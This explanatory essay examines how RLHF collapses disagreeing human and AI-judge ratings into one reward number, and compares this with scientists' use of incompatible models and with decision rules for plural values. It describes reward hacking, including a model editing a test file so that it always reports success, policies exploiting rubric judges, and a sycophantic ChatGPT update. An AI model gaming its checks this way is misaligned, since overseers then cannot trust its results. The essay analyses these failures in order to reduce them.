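# Should reward signals keep disagreement or reduce it to one number?

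## How human judgments become one reward number

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of the models' responses. A model that has only learned to predict text writes fluently, but many of its answers are unhelpful, misleading or unsafe. Developers therefore add a phase called post-training, in which the model writes responses, each response gets a score, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score is usually a single number, called a scalar reward.

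A reward number combines many people's judgments, and people disagree. A detailed answer that pleases one reader may be too long for another. Models built to predict human judgments also differ in the scores they give the same response. Most training methods eventually reduce these differing judgments and scores to one number. This hides disagreement that might have exposed mistakes in the reward, which a model can learn to exploit. The resulting model may also fail to reflect minority preferences.

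### Comparisons and the reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard procedure. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good answers that people have written. Raters then compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much raters would like a response. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses earn more reward. At this stage, researchers call the language model the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over responses.

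Comparisons are popular because most people can choose between two drafts, while few can write the ideal reply to a delicate question. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and 1,500 people in 75 countries. When a participant asked who the South African president was, one model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking recent sources, and the participant chose that answer. Such a comparison records which response the participant preferred, but not how strongly or why.

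To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. It makes the chance of preferring response A to response B a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt and r(x, A) is the reward for giving response A to it. Equal rewards mean a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Fitting the reward model means choosing r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If y⁺ is the response that won a comparison and y⁻ the one that lost, the training algorithm minimises

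L(r) = −Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

over all comparisons. In practice r is usually a language model whose last layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. Only differences in reward have meaning, since adding 10 to every response's score would leave all the predicted choices as they were.

The formula uses the same reward, r, for every rater. Suppose 60 out of 100 raters choose A over B. All 100 might lean slightly towards A, or 60 might always choose A and 40 always choose B. The fitted reward is the same in both cases. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that the usual reading is the first, which treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicting choices as noisy observations of a common truth.

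Some researchers relax this by giving each rater a choice consistency κ, so that the chance of choosing A becomes σ(κ · (r(x, A) − r(x, B))). A high κ means the rater's choices follow the rewards closely, and a κ of zero means the rater chooses at random. But all raters still share the same r, so a rater who consistently wants something different gets a low κ, just as a careless rater would.

### The policy and its penalty

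Once the reward model exists, developers could simply train the policy to maximise reward. That tends to go badly, because the reward model is only dependable for responses similar to those that raters compared. So they subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With π for the policy and π₀ for the starting model, the aim is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses y. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) over those responses. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they separate. The KL coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. (Notation varies: Liu and colleagues write τ for this coefficient, and Halpern and colleagues use β for its inverse.)

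This problem has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward. Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Training only approaches this optimum, often using proximal policy optimisation, which limits how far the policy can change in each update.

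Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, starts from the same solution and rearranges it to express the reward in terms of the ratio of π to π₀. Z(x) cancels when this expression is put into the Bradley–Terry model, so developers can fit the policy directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model. The method still assumes one underlying reward.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking happens when a policy raises its measured reward by exploiting errors in the measure, without improving what the measure stands for. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), for example, the model has to write an arithmetic expression that equals a target number, and a test file checks the result. Solving the problem earns a reward of 1, but the model can get the same reward without solving it by editing the test file to always report success.

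The failures are milder with learned rewards. Liu and colleagues mention repetitive, wordy or stylistically exaggerated responses that score well with the reward model but badly with people. They explain that a reward model can be accurate on average and still fail when a policy is trained to maximise its reward. Training favours the responses with the highest predicted reward, and some of these rank highest because the reward model overrates them. As the policy changes, it also produces responses unlike any that raters compared, and the reward model has the least evidence for scoring these. The same problem can occur without training the policy. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses and returns the one with the highest reward, so it is more likely to find an overrated response as N grows.

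### AI judges and checkable answers

Human comparisons now supply only part of the reward. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For harder ones, the policy network replaces the conventional scalar reward model and judges responses itself, guided by written criteria and a small set of human annotations. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on another large language model, describes a similar division. Rule-based programs check logic, code and instruction-following. For tasks that can't be checked this way, a reasoning model compares each response with a fixed reference, and its confidence is converted into a Bradley–Terry win rate that serves as the reward.

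Checkable answers leave less room for disagreement, though two checking programs can still differ on whether an unusual but correct expression matches the reference answer. In the Step 3.5 Flash experiments, replacing a standard rule-based mathematics checker with a model-based one improved results in science and technical subjects by 2.0% on average. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise found that a strong model-based checker matters most when answers are hard to verify. These disagreements are about facts, but people can also disagree about what to reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that a developer who can verify correctness must still decide whether style or length should count, and how much.

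Disagreement among AI judges is easier to see. In *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026), a judge model was about 86% consistent with itself over repeated trials, while different judge models agreed about 76% of the time. Repeating the question averages out a judge's randomness but doesn't remove the differences between judges. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found agreement particularly weak on cultural sensitivity, where one would expect people to disagree too.

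AI judges often grade responses with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. The judge answers yes or no on each criterion, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns by meeting desirable criteria and avoiding undesirable ones. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how far a policy can exploit such a reward. They trained a small open model on medical and science questions, using one judge to supply the reward, and had a panel of three stronger judges grade the same responses against the same rubrics.

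When the training judge was weak, its scores rose sharply while the panel's levelled off. The researchers then looked at criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit. The share of that credit that all three panel judges rejected grew during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%. Disagreement between judges was thus a good sign of hacking, but not a complete one, because judges who share a rubric can agree and all miss what it leaves out. Even after training with the stronger judge, judges applying the rubric favoured the trained model, while judges working without it rated the original model's responses better. The trained model had improved mostly in completeness, while its factual correctness and conciseness had declined.

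### Value disagreement and error disagreement

"Disagreement" here can mean two things. In value disagreement, people judge the same response differently because they want different things, and none of them need be mistaken. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a cautious answer, which is welcome where safety is at stake but irritating in casual conversation. In error disagreement, reward models score the same response differently because at least one of them is wrong. For example, two reward models fitted to the same comparisons may give very different scores to an unfamiliar response.

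More data can reduce disagreement between reward models, but it doesn't remove real disagreement between people. If 40% of people really do want B, another million comparisons will measure that share more precisely without shrinking it. If two reward models differ because neither was trained on enough similar responses, more comparisons should reduce the difference. Statisticians similarly distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which is inherent in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge. *RewardUQ* (2026) uses this distinction to separate variability in preferences from the reward model's own uncertainty.

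*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures disagreement among models and variability among human annotations separately, but then uses both to adjust the score of an action. It treats the annotations as noisy samples of one reward, which is reasonable if the annotators are making mistakes. But if they want different things, the policy learns to avoid whatever people disagree about, which could include the responses a minority values.

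In real data, the causes of disagreement between raters are hard to tell apart. Raters misread, get tired and click the wrong button, and the resulting labels look the same as those from raters who disagree after careful thought. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters out labels that logically contradict each other and treats the remaining variation as real subjective difference, but this misses mistakes that don't produce a contradiction. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels with three annotators per post, acknowledges that a 2–1 split may mean that one annotator has a different threshold for offence or misread the post. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds ambiguity in the text as another cause. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) defends rater variation as an expression of human values but acknowledges that distinguishing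 it from error is still a practical challenge.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues for a further possibility, that some answers express no stable preference because the rater had none until someone asked. A single vote per person cannot distinguish these answers from stable preferences. Asking the same people again would help, because a stable preference should produce the same answer, while a slip or passing whim often would not.

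### Four places where disagreement can vanish

Disagreement can first be lost in the label. If three raters split 2–1 between responses A and B, the dataset may record only that A won. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems take a majority vote before fitting a model, so a 60% preference enters the reward model as if it were unanimous. Developers may also filter out contested items or give them less weight. Labels from AI judges can be simplified too. For research reports, the Step 3.5 Flash team had an AI judge grade each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied, then reduced the three grades to two because the middle one often failed to match experts' preferences.

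Disagreement that survives labelling can still be lost in the reward model, which gives each response a single score no matter how many raters judged it. Fitting the model to pooled comparisons in effect combines the raters' preferences under a particular voting rule. Disagreement can also be lost when developers combine several rewards. A weighted sum fixes how much accuracy to trade for politeness, and it leaves out the views of anyone who would weigh them differently. The weights affect how a model behaves. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that was sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with and flatter users. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

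Finally, optimising the policy can eliminate a minority view even when the labels, the reward model and the weights have all recorded it correctly.

### From a 60% majority to 98%

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and 60% of raters prefer A and 40% prefer B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. This is a perfect fit, since the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is σ(0.405), or 60%.

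For two responses the formula for the optimal policy reduces to

π(A)/π(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) · exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

If the starting model is equally likely to produce A and B, the first ratio is 1. At β = 1 the odds are then 1.5 to 1, and the policy gives A 60% of the time, the same rate at which the raters choose it. At β = 0.1 the exponent is ten times larger, so the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, and the policy gives A about 98% of the time. The table adds an intermediate β and a starting model that is more likely to produce B.

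| KL coefficient β | Trained policy's share of A, if the starting share was 50% | Trained policy's share of A, if the starting share was 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 94% |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, analysed this effect in general. They cite disagreement rates of 37% and 23% from two early RLHF projects, so contested comparisons are common. The policy is guaranteed to reproduce the reward model's proportions only when β is 1 and the starting model gives both responses equal probability. Real starting models are far from even. When the researchers sampled pairs of responses from two small models, the model often gave one response nearly all of the pair's probability, perhaps because the two differed in length. With no penalty, the optimal policy gives A every time even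 if only 51% of people prefer it.

β can be very low in practice. Step 3.5 Flash used 0.001 in its final stage. At that value, if the reward is a win rate and training reaches the optimum, a difference of one percentage point would multiply the odds by e^10, or about 22,000. Stopping early keeps the policy nearer to its starting model, but as Xiao and colleagues observe, the policy still moves toward the same optimum.

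They propose replacing the KL penalty with a reward for spreading probability over responses, which makes the optimal share of each response proportional to exp(r(x, y)), or 60/40 in this example. On a measure they devised, a version that applies the new term only to plausible text brought the policy 29% to 41% closer to the reward model's proportions than standard RLHF did. At β = 0.1, the larger model's responses also became more than 50% longer. The experiments used models of 1.3 billion and 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, but the formula does not depend on model size.

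Whether choosing A 98% of the time is a failure depends on why 40% of the raters chose B. If the question has a correct answer and B is wrong, a policy that matched the raters would be wrong 40% of the time, so concentrating on A is an improvement. If B suits those people better, the policy almost never gives them the answer that suits them.

The same multiplication applies to errors in the reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the effect of an imperfect reward grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. Suppose raters are evenly divided between A and B, but the reward model overrates A by 0.405. At β = 0.1 the policy will again give A about 98% of the time, so no one could tell from its responses whether raters were evenly divided or 40% of them wanted B.

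## Why some philosophers of science keep incompatible models

Scientists also work with models that disagree about the same thing, and they don't always reduce them to one. Some keep several models because comparing them can expose errors. Others keep them because each model answers questions the rest can't.

### What a single model has to give up

The ecologist Richard Levins made an early case for using several models in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). Biologists were then trying to combine genetics with ecology. A faithful model might have needed 100 simultaneous differential equations and hundreds of parameters, some of which would have taken a lifetime to measure. Computers could not have solved the equations, and even if they had, nobody would have understood the solution. Biologists had to simplify, and what they could leave out depended on what they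 wanted to know.

Levins argued that no manageable model can maximise generality, realism and precision together. Fishery biologists gave up generality, measuring one population closely to make exact predictions about it. Physicists who moved into biology tended to give up realism, using predator-prey equations that covered many species but ignored time lags and differences in the animals' physical condition. Levins and his colleague Robert MacArthur gave up precision. They might assume only that a curve rises, and predict only that one quantity will exceed another. Because these three goals conflict, Levins thought a satisfactory theory would usually be a cluster of such models.

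Every model in the cluster contains false assumptions, so any result might come from a simplification rather than from the biology. Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but make different simplifications. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", and he called a result that appears in all of the models a "robust theorem".

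The main example was the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a wide range of conditions. In one model, a species has a fixed amount of fitness, C, to divide among environments, and environment s occurs with frequency P(s). If the environments are spread over space and each individual meets many of them, growth depends on the ordinary average of fitness. The best strategy is then to put everything into the commonest environment. If the environments alternate over time, fitness multiplies from one generation to the next, so growth depends on the average of its logarithm. The best allocation becomes C · P(s). With two environments at 60% and 40%, the species specialises completely in the first case and divides its fitness 60/40 in the second. (A policy trained without a KL penalty always gives the majority's answer for the same reason as the specialist, since expected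 reward is also an ordinary average.)

That model treats the environments as completely different. Another of Levins's models has two environments, and a trait suited to one can also help in the other. Both models ignore inheritance, so Levins added a third with a single gene in two variants. All three link uncertainty to broader ranges.

### Whether agreement between false models is evidence

The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober rejected both the trade-off and the argument from agreement. Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, compared two equations for the growth of a population N:

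dN/dt = rN and dN/dt = rN + αN²

The second model includes the first as the special case α = 0, so it is more general. It also accounts for crowding, which makes it more realistic. If one change can improve both qualities, the trade-off seems to disappear.

In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) agreed that a poor model can often be improved in every respect, but argued that near the limit of what is achievable, more of one quality means less of another. Levins also denied that zero is just another value of the crowding parameter α, because even slight crowding gives a population a size at which it stops growing, and without crowding there is no such size.

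The objection to robustness is more serious. If several models all imply a result R and one of them is true, R must be true. But Levins had said that all models are partly false, and agreement among false models doesn't establish R.

Levins replied by dividing each model into a shared core, C, and its own simplifications, V₁, V₂ and so on. If C implies a result, R, when combined with each set of simplifications, then R follows from C whenever at least one set holds. If the sets cover every possibility, C implies R by itself. Real models never cover every possibility, but the more widely their simplifications vary, the more reason there is to think R depends on the core. Biologists still need observations to find out whether the core is true.

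This answers the logical objection but leaves a practical one. As *Derivational Robustness and Independence* points out, a result can be false because all the models share a false component that produces it. Levins's 1966 paper contains a good example. The logistic equation describes a population x with growth rate r in an environment that can support K individuals:

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

This equation led to the conclusion that a higher growth rate, r, means a smaller average population, and a different model with many predator and prey species gave the same result. Levins traced both results to the fact that a high r in these models also makes a population crash faster when it is too large, which nobody had intended r to mean. Adding deaths from outside predators, −px, can reverse the conclusion, because the population then settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r.

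Agreement between models is informative only if their errors are sufficiently independent. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) explains that Bayesian accounts usually express this condition in terms of probability. Suppose three models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and both answers are equally likely at the start. If their errors are independent and all three answer "yes", the odds in favour of yes are 0.8³ to 0.2³, or 64 to 1. If they always make the same mistakes, the odds are only 4 to 1, as with a single model.

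The AI judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments were sometimes closer to the second case, because judges using the same rubric could all miss what it left out. Reward models fitted to the same comparisons can also share errors, and researchers can measure how correlated those errors are.

### Contradictory models of the nucleus

Levins's models shared a core, but models of the atomic nucleus can contradict each other even about what a nucleus is like. The philosopher Margaret Morrison discussed these models in *One Phenomenon, Many Models* (2011). *Multiple Models, One Explanation* (Lisciandra and Korbmacher, 2021) cites her figure of more than 30 mutually inconsistent models in use.

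The liquid-drop model treats the nucleus as a drop of incompressible fluid. It assumes that strong forces tightly constrain the protons and neutrons, according to the Columbia Electronic Encyclopedia's entry *nucleus, in physics*. The shell model instead lets each particle move independently within the nucleus, an approach that Inglis, in *Nuclear Models*, compares to Bohr's model of the atom.

Physicists use the liquid-drop model to explain how nuclear fission releases energy. It also accounts well for alpha decay, but according to the FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Shell model*, it can't explain spin, magnetic properties or the stability of individual nuclei. The shell model explains why nuclei are unusually stable when they have certain "magic numbers" of protons or neutrons, including 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126. Physicists have partly succeeded in combining the best features of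 both models, but they keep the separate models because each explains facts that the other doesn't.

One objection is that contradictory models can't all be true. Some respond by treating the models as tools for calculation that don't describe the nucleus. Another response is perspectivism, the view that each model represents the nucleus from a particular theoretical perspective. Massimi (2018), in *Perspectival modeling*, reports that Morrison found perspectivism unhelpful because it also ends up treating the models as mere tools. Morrison's example therefore shows that contradictory models can be useful, but it doesn't settle what the nucleus is like. Not every group of models is contradictory, however. Lisciandra and Korbmacher note that Morrison considered different models of turbulent fluids compatible.

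Massimi replies that the contradiction arises only if we require each model to identify the essential properties of the nucleus, with its parts matching parts of the real nucleus. Massimi rejects that requirement and describes a class of "perspectival models" whose purpose is to explore what might exist.

The main example comes from ATLAS, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider. Physicists were looking for supersymmetric particles, hypothetical partners of the known ones. Even a reduced version of the theory had 19 adjustable parameters, too many to test every combination, so the ATLAS team selected 310,327 combinations from a pool of 500 million. Each combination is a model that predicts a different set of particles, and the predictions conflict. The Higgsino, for instance, has a mass of 2,800 GeV in one model and 4,000 GeV in another. Physicists keep these models in order to rule them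 out, and Massimi counts it as progress even if the data eventually exclude them all. Averaging the models would defeat this purpose, because the average of those two masses is 3,400 GeV, which neither model predicts.

This defence works well for particles that may not exist, but it is less satisfying for the nucleus, which does exist and which physicists want to describe. The more modest claim that each model is partly true seems easier to defend there.

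### Keeping rival systems in chemistry

Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, thinks scientists should actively maintain alternatives and sometimes revive abandoned ones. Chang made this case in *Is Water H2O?* (2012) and summarised it in a lecture, *History and Philosophy of Science in the Service of Scientific Pluralism* (2016). Chang wants to keep "systems of practice", which include methods and aims as well as theories.

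One of Chang's examples is phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought escaped from things as they burned. They explained smelting by supposing that charcoal passed its phlogiston to the ore, turning the ore into metal. Joseph Priestley thought hydrogen might be pure phlogiston. He predicted that heating a metal's ore in hydrogen would produce metal and use up the gas, and it did. Antoine Lavoisier explained the same result differently, saying that the hydrogen had combined with oxygen from the ore to make water.

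Lavoisier's theory won, although it needed an imaginary substance of its own, caloric, to explain heat. Chang argues that chemists should have kept both systems, and that phlogiston, which some of them had linked to electricity, might have led them to the electron sooner. This is hard to assess because it depends on a history that didn't happen. Chang's account of nineteenth-century chemistry is better evidence, because chemists then really did keep several systems:

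| System | What chemists worked from | What they wanted to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-only | The weights in which substances combine | What each substance is made of |
| Electrochemical | Splitting substances with electric current | Why atoms attract each other and react |
| Volume and weight | Volumes of gases as well as weights | How many atoms each molecule contains |
| Substitution | Replacing part of a molecule with something else | How to classify organic compounds |
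| Geometric | Ideas from the study of crystals, in many cases | How atoms are arranged in space |

By the 1860s the idea of valency, the number of bonds an atom can form, had allowed chemists to combine the last three systems and agree that water was H₂O, about 50 years after John Dalton proposed HO. But organic chemists had to stop asking why bonds form and break. Many electrochemists kept working with electrical attraction, and their research led to the discovery of ions.

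Chang argues that scientists who want a unified theory benefit from developing several systems until one arrives, even if a critic is right to take this history as evidence that pluralism is temporary. Anyone unsure which theory is right should keep every theory with a reasonable chance of being true, and watch how those chances change with new evidence. Chang also expects new divisions to follow each unification, as they did in chemistry.

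Other pluralists disagree about how permanent the divisions are. Massimi's review of Stéphanie Ruphy's *Scientific Pluralism Reconsidered* contrasts Ruphy's goal of "compatible pluralism" with an earlier view that some accounts can't be integrated without losing content. In the history of chemistry, some systems merged and others remained separate, so that history doesn't settle the question. It does suggest that if chemists had merged everything in 1820, they would have lost work that the later synthesis needed.

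### Knowing which model to use

Scientists can also combine models without merging them into one theory. Chang's favourite example is GPS. Engineers use Newtonian physics to keep the satellites in place, while the satellites' atomic clocks depend on quantum mechanics and need corrections from relativity. The driver's directions treat the ground as flat. These theories don't fit together neatly, but the system works because its engineers know which to use for each part. Similarly, a physicist needs to know that the liquid-drop model is suitable for studying fission but poor for predicting a nucleus's spin.

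Lisciandra and Korbmacher point out that inconsistent models can't each be assigned their own question when they all address the same one. Climate scientists, for example, run models with different structures and starting conditions to predict the same climate, so they look for results that hold across the whole set. That agreement supports a result only if the models' errors are independent enough.

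Lisciandra and Korbmacher argue that such models can also share an explanation. In economics, several incompatible theories of trade lead to the same equation, in which trade between two countries grows with the size of their economies and falls with distance. Economists can use this common structure without deciding which theory is right. Lisciandra and Korbmacher distinguish sharing an explanation from having evidence that it is true.

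A developer with several rewards faces the same choice. If one reward favours caution and another favours directness, the developer needs a way to decide which applies to a question about medicine and which to a joke. In training, a program or another AI model may make that decision millions of times. Each time it picks the wrong reward, the policy learns from it, even if both rewards are accurate for the prompts they were meant for.

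### Where the comparison with rewards breaks down

In both science and reward modelling, a summary can hide its causes. Levins noted that biologists may describe changing weather, patchy habitats and scarce food with one variable, environmental uncertainty. The variable is useful, but nobody can tell from it which cause was present, so Levins wanted additional models to supply that information. A scalar reward likewise doesn't show whether raters shared a mild preference or were firmly split.

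The comparison also works fairly well for error disagreement. If two reward models try to predict the same person's judgment, that person can show which was closer. Until that happens, keeping both makes sense for the reasons Levins and Chang give. But training changes a policy to suit its reward, and nothing similar happens to nuclei when physicists use the liquid-drop model. Reward models whose errors look independent on ordinary responses could still fail together on the unusual ones that training finds. Agreement between reward models is therefore some evidence against reward hacking, but weaker evidence than agreement between models provides in physics.

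The comparison with scientific models fits value disagreement less well. Chang tells a joke about a pupil accused of copying a brother's essay, "My Dog", who explains that it's the same dog. Scientists can likewise describe the same thing in many ways, and Levins wrote that the conflict between models is about method, not nature. But when 40% of people prefer a different answer, there may be no fact that shows they are wrong. A response that everyone accepts may still be a sensible choice, but agreement does not make it more true. Keeping only what everyone agrees on would also discard whatever the minority alone wants.

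Chang's argument from different aims applies more directly. Chang says people want different things from science and no single system is likely to satisfy them all. The same is true of people using a language model, which is a reason to keep separate rewards even after all the errors are gone. Hedging between theories, by contrast, justifies keeping them only until the evidence settles the matter.

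In his own work, Levins had two reasonable formulas for how broad a range of conditions a species uses, and no experiment could settle the choice between them. The formulas ranked some Puerto Rican fruit flies differently. *Drosophila melanogaster* came out broader than a species labelled X6 on one measure, 14.4 to 13.9, and narrower on the other, 10.5 to 12.0. Levins said that neither measure was the true one and recommended reporting both.

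Biologists can publish two columns of numbers, and scientists can leave a question open for a long time. Chang describes how chemists disagreed for about a century over why electrolysis releases hydrogen and oxygen at separate places, even as their experimental methods became more standard. They could do the same experiment without agreeing on the explanation. But when people disagree about how an AI model should answer, they disagree about what it should do, and it has to respond before they agree. The scientific examples don't show whether it can choose well without putting people's competing values on a single scale.

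## Whether an agent can choose without a single scale of value

An AI model that must choose between answers that different people want seems to need a common measure of how good each answer is. Several theorems in economics appear to show that any rational agent behaves as if it had such a measure. Critics reply that these theorems assume too much, especially that the agent can already rank every pair of options.

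### The case for one scale

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known of these theorems in the 1940s. It concerns lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, explain its four assumptions, or axioms, using choices between fruit and chocolate:

| Axiom | What it requires |
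|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good |
| Transitivity | An agent that prefers an apple to a banana, and a banana to chocolate, also prefers an apple to chocolate |
| Independence | An agent that prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to a coin toss for a banana or chocolate |
| Continuity | If a banana ranks between the other two, some gamble between an apple and chocolate is exactly as good as a banana |

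An agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when each outcome can be assigned a number, called its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Continuity lets us find these numbers by comparing outcomes with lotteries. If the apple has a utility of 1 and the chocolate 0, and the agent finds a banana exactly as good as a 70% chance of an apple and a 30% chance of chocolate, then the banana's utility is 0.7.

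The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, as it is for temperature scales. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves the preferences unchanged. The theorem therefore gives each person a scale but no way to compare it with anyone else's.

Money-pump arguments are meant to show why a rational agent should obey the axioms. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to chocolate, and chocolate to an apple. Starting with an apple, this person will pay a cent to swap it for chocolate, another to swap that for a banana, and a third to get the apple back. The argument assumes that the person will pay for each preferred swap and won't look ahead. Someone who foresees these trades can refuse the first one, although philosophers have designed more elaborate pumps for people who plan.

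The economist John Harsanyi extended the case for one scale to groups in 1955. He assumed that each person's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that society's preferences satisfy them too, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Society's utility is then a weighted sum of the individual utilities. If society also prefers one option to another whenever at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the other, the weights can all be positive. The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be, and it applies to cases where everyone agrees on the probabilities.

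The most disputed assumption is that independence applies to society. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a medicine and two patients need it equally. If society is indifferent about which patient gets it, independence requires that it also be indifferent between choosing a patient outright and tossing a coin. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a toss can be better because it gives both patients a fair chance.

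### Values without a common measure

In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), the philosopher Isaiah Berlin rejected the idea that all good things fit on one scale. He argued that values such as liberty and equality can conflict, so pursuing one may mean sacrificing some of the other. People can rank two options and still regret what they gave up, so such conflicts don't refute the theorems. A stronger challenge is that people sometimes have no ranking at all.

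Suppose someone can't decide between a career in law and one in philosophy. If the two were exactly equally good, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the matter, but often it doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses this insensitivity to small improvements to distinguish having no preference from being indifferent. Observers can use the same test, even though the person eventually has to take one of the jobs.

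The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options, such as a career in law and one in philosophy, can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Options on a par are still comparable, because a sufficiently miserable job in law would clearly be worse than a good one in philosophy. Critics reply that one career may be better and the person doesn't know which, or that "better" is too vague to settle close cases. If they are right, careful thought or a more exact definition might restore a complete ranking.

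In *Hard Choices* (1986), Isaac Levi argued that people often have to act before they have resolved their conflicts of value, and that a rational act then only has to be "admissible", not best. He represented unresolved values by a set of utility functions and unresolved beliefs by a set of probability functions. The philosopher James Joyce compares such a set of probability functions to a committee whose members each hold exact opinions and which as a whole represents one person.

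Sets of probabilities are meant for cases where the evidence is too thin to support an exact number. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. No particular probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems justified. More evidence about the bag would help, as it does with error disagreement. A set of utilities can represent value disagreement, which may remain after all the evidence is in.

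### Three answers and five rules

Suppose two value functions score three possible answers. Answer A scores 10 on the first and 0 on the second, written (10, 0). B scores (0, 10) and C scores (4, 4). The functions might represent the preferences of two groups of users, with C as a compromise that neither group likes much.

Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, sets out several decision rules for sets of probabilities. The same rules can be applied to values:

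| Rule | Which answers it allows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight mean | Those with the highest average score | A or B |
| Maxmin | Those whose lowest score is highest | C |
| Maximax | Those whose highest score is highest | A or B |
| Levi's rule, or E-admissibility | Those that are best under some weighting | A or B |
| Maximality | Those that no single alternative beats on both functions | A, B or C |

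The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler developed maxmin in 1989 for people who are unsure of the probabilities. It ranks options by their lowest expected utility under any of the probability functions the person considers possible. Suppose an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, but prefer "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow". The first choice requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the opposite, so no exact probabilities justify both. Under maxmin, both are reasonable because red has a one-third chance of winning while blue might have none, and "blue or yellow" has a two-thirds chance while "red or yellow" might have only one-third.

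Levi's rule rejects C because no weighting of the two utility functions makes it best. If the first function has weight w and the second 1 − w, A scores 10w, B scores 10(1 − w) and C scores 4, so either A or B always scores at least 5. *Conditional Choice with a Vacuous Second Tier* gives the general rule, under which an option is admissible if it maximises expected utility for some pair of a probability function and a utility function from the agent's sets. If C scored 6 on both functions, it would be best for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. Levi's rule would then admit it, provided that the agent's set of utility functions included weighted averages of the two, not just the two functions themselves.

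Maximality is less strict because it compares answers in pairs. C beats A on the second function and beats B on the first, so neither A nor B rules it out.

The sensible rule depends on why the scores differ. Suppose they come from two reward models that predict the same person's judgment, and one of them is right. If each is equally likely to be right, A is worth 5 on average and C only 4. But training tends to find responses that a reward model overrates, so a score of 10 that the other model contradicts is suspect. If that score has less than a 40% chance of being right, C is better. This is the basic argument for taking the minimum over reward models to reduce reward hacking.

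If the scores instead describe two groups, both can be right, because A can be worth 10 to one group and nothing to the other. Choosing C then gives priority to whoever would otherwise do worst. Training methods that apply maxmin to groups are based on the same judgment about fairness.

### Changing the units changes the choice

Multiplying the second function by ten doesn't change any preference it represents. The scores become (10, 0) for A, (0, 100) for B and (4, 40) for C, and the averages become 5, 50 and 22. A and B used to tie on the average, but now B has the highest. Before averaging, someone has to decide how many points on one scale equal a point on the other, and the preferences don't determine this.

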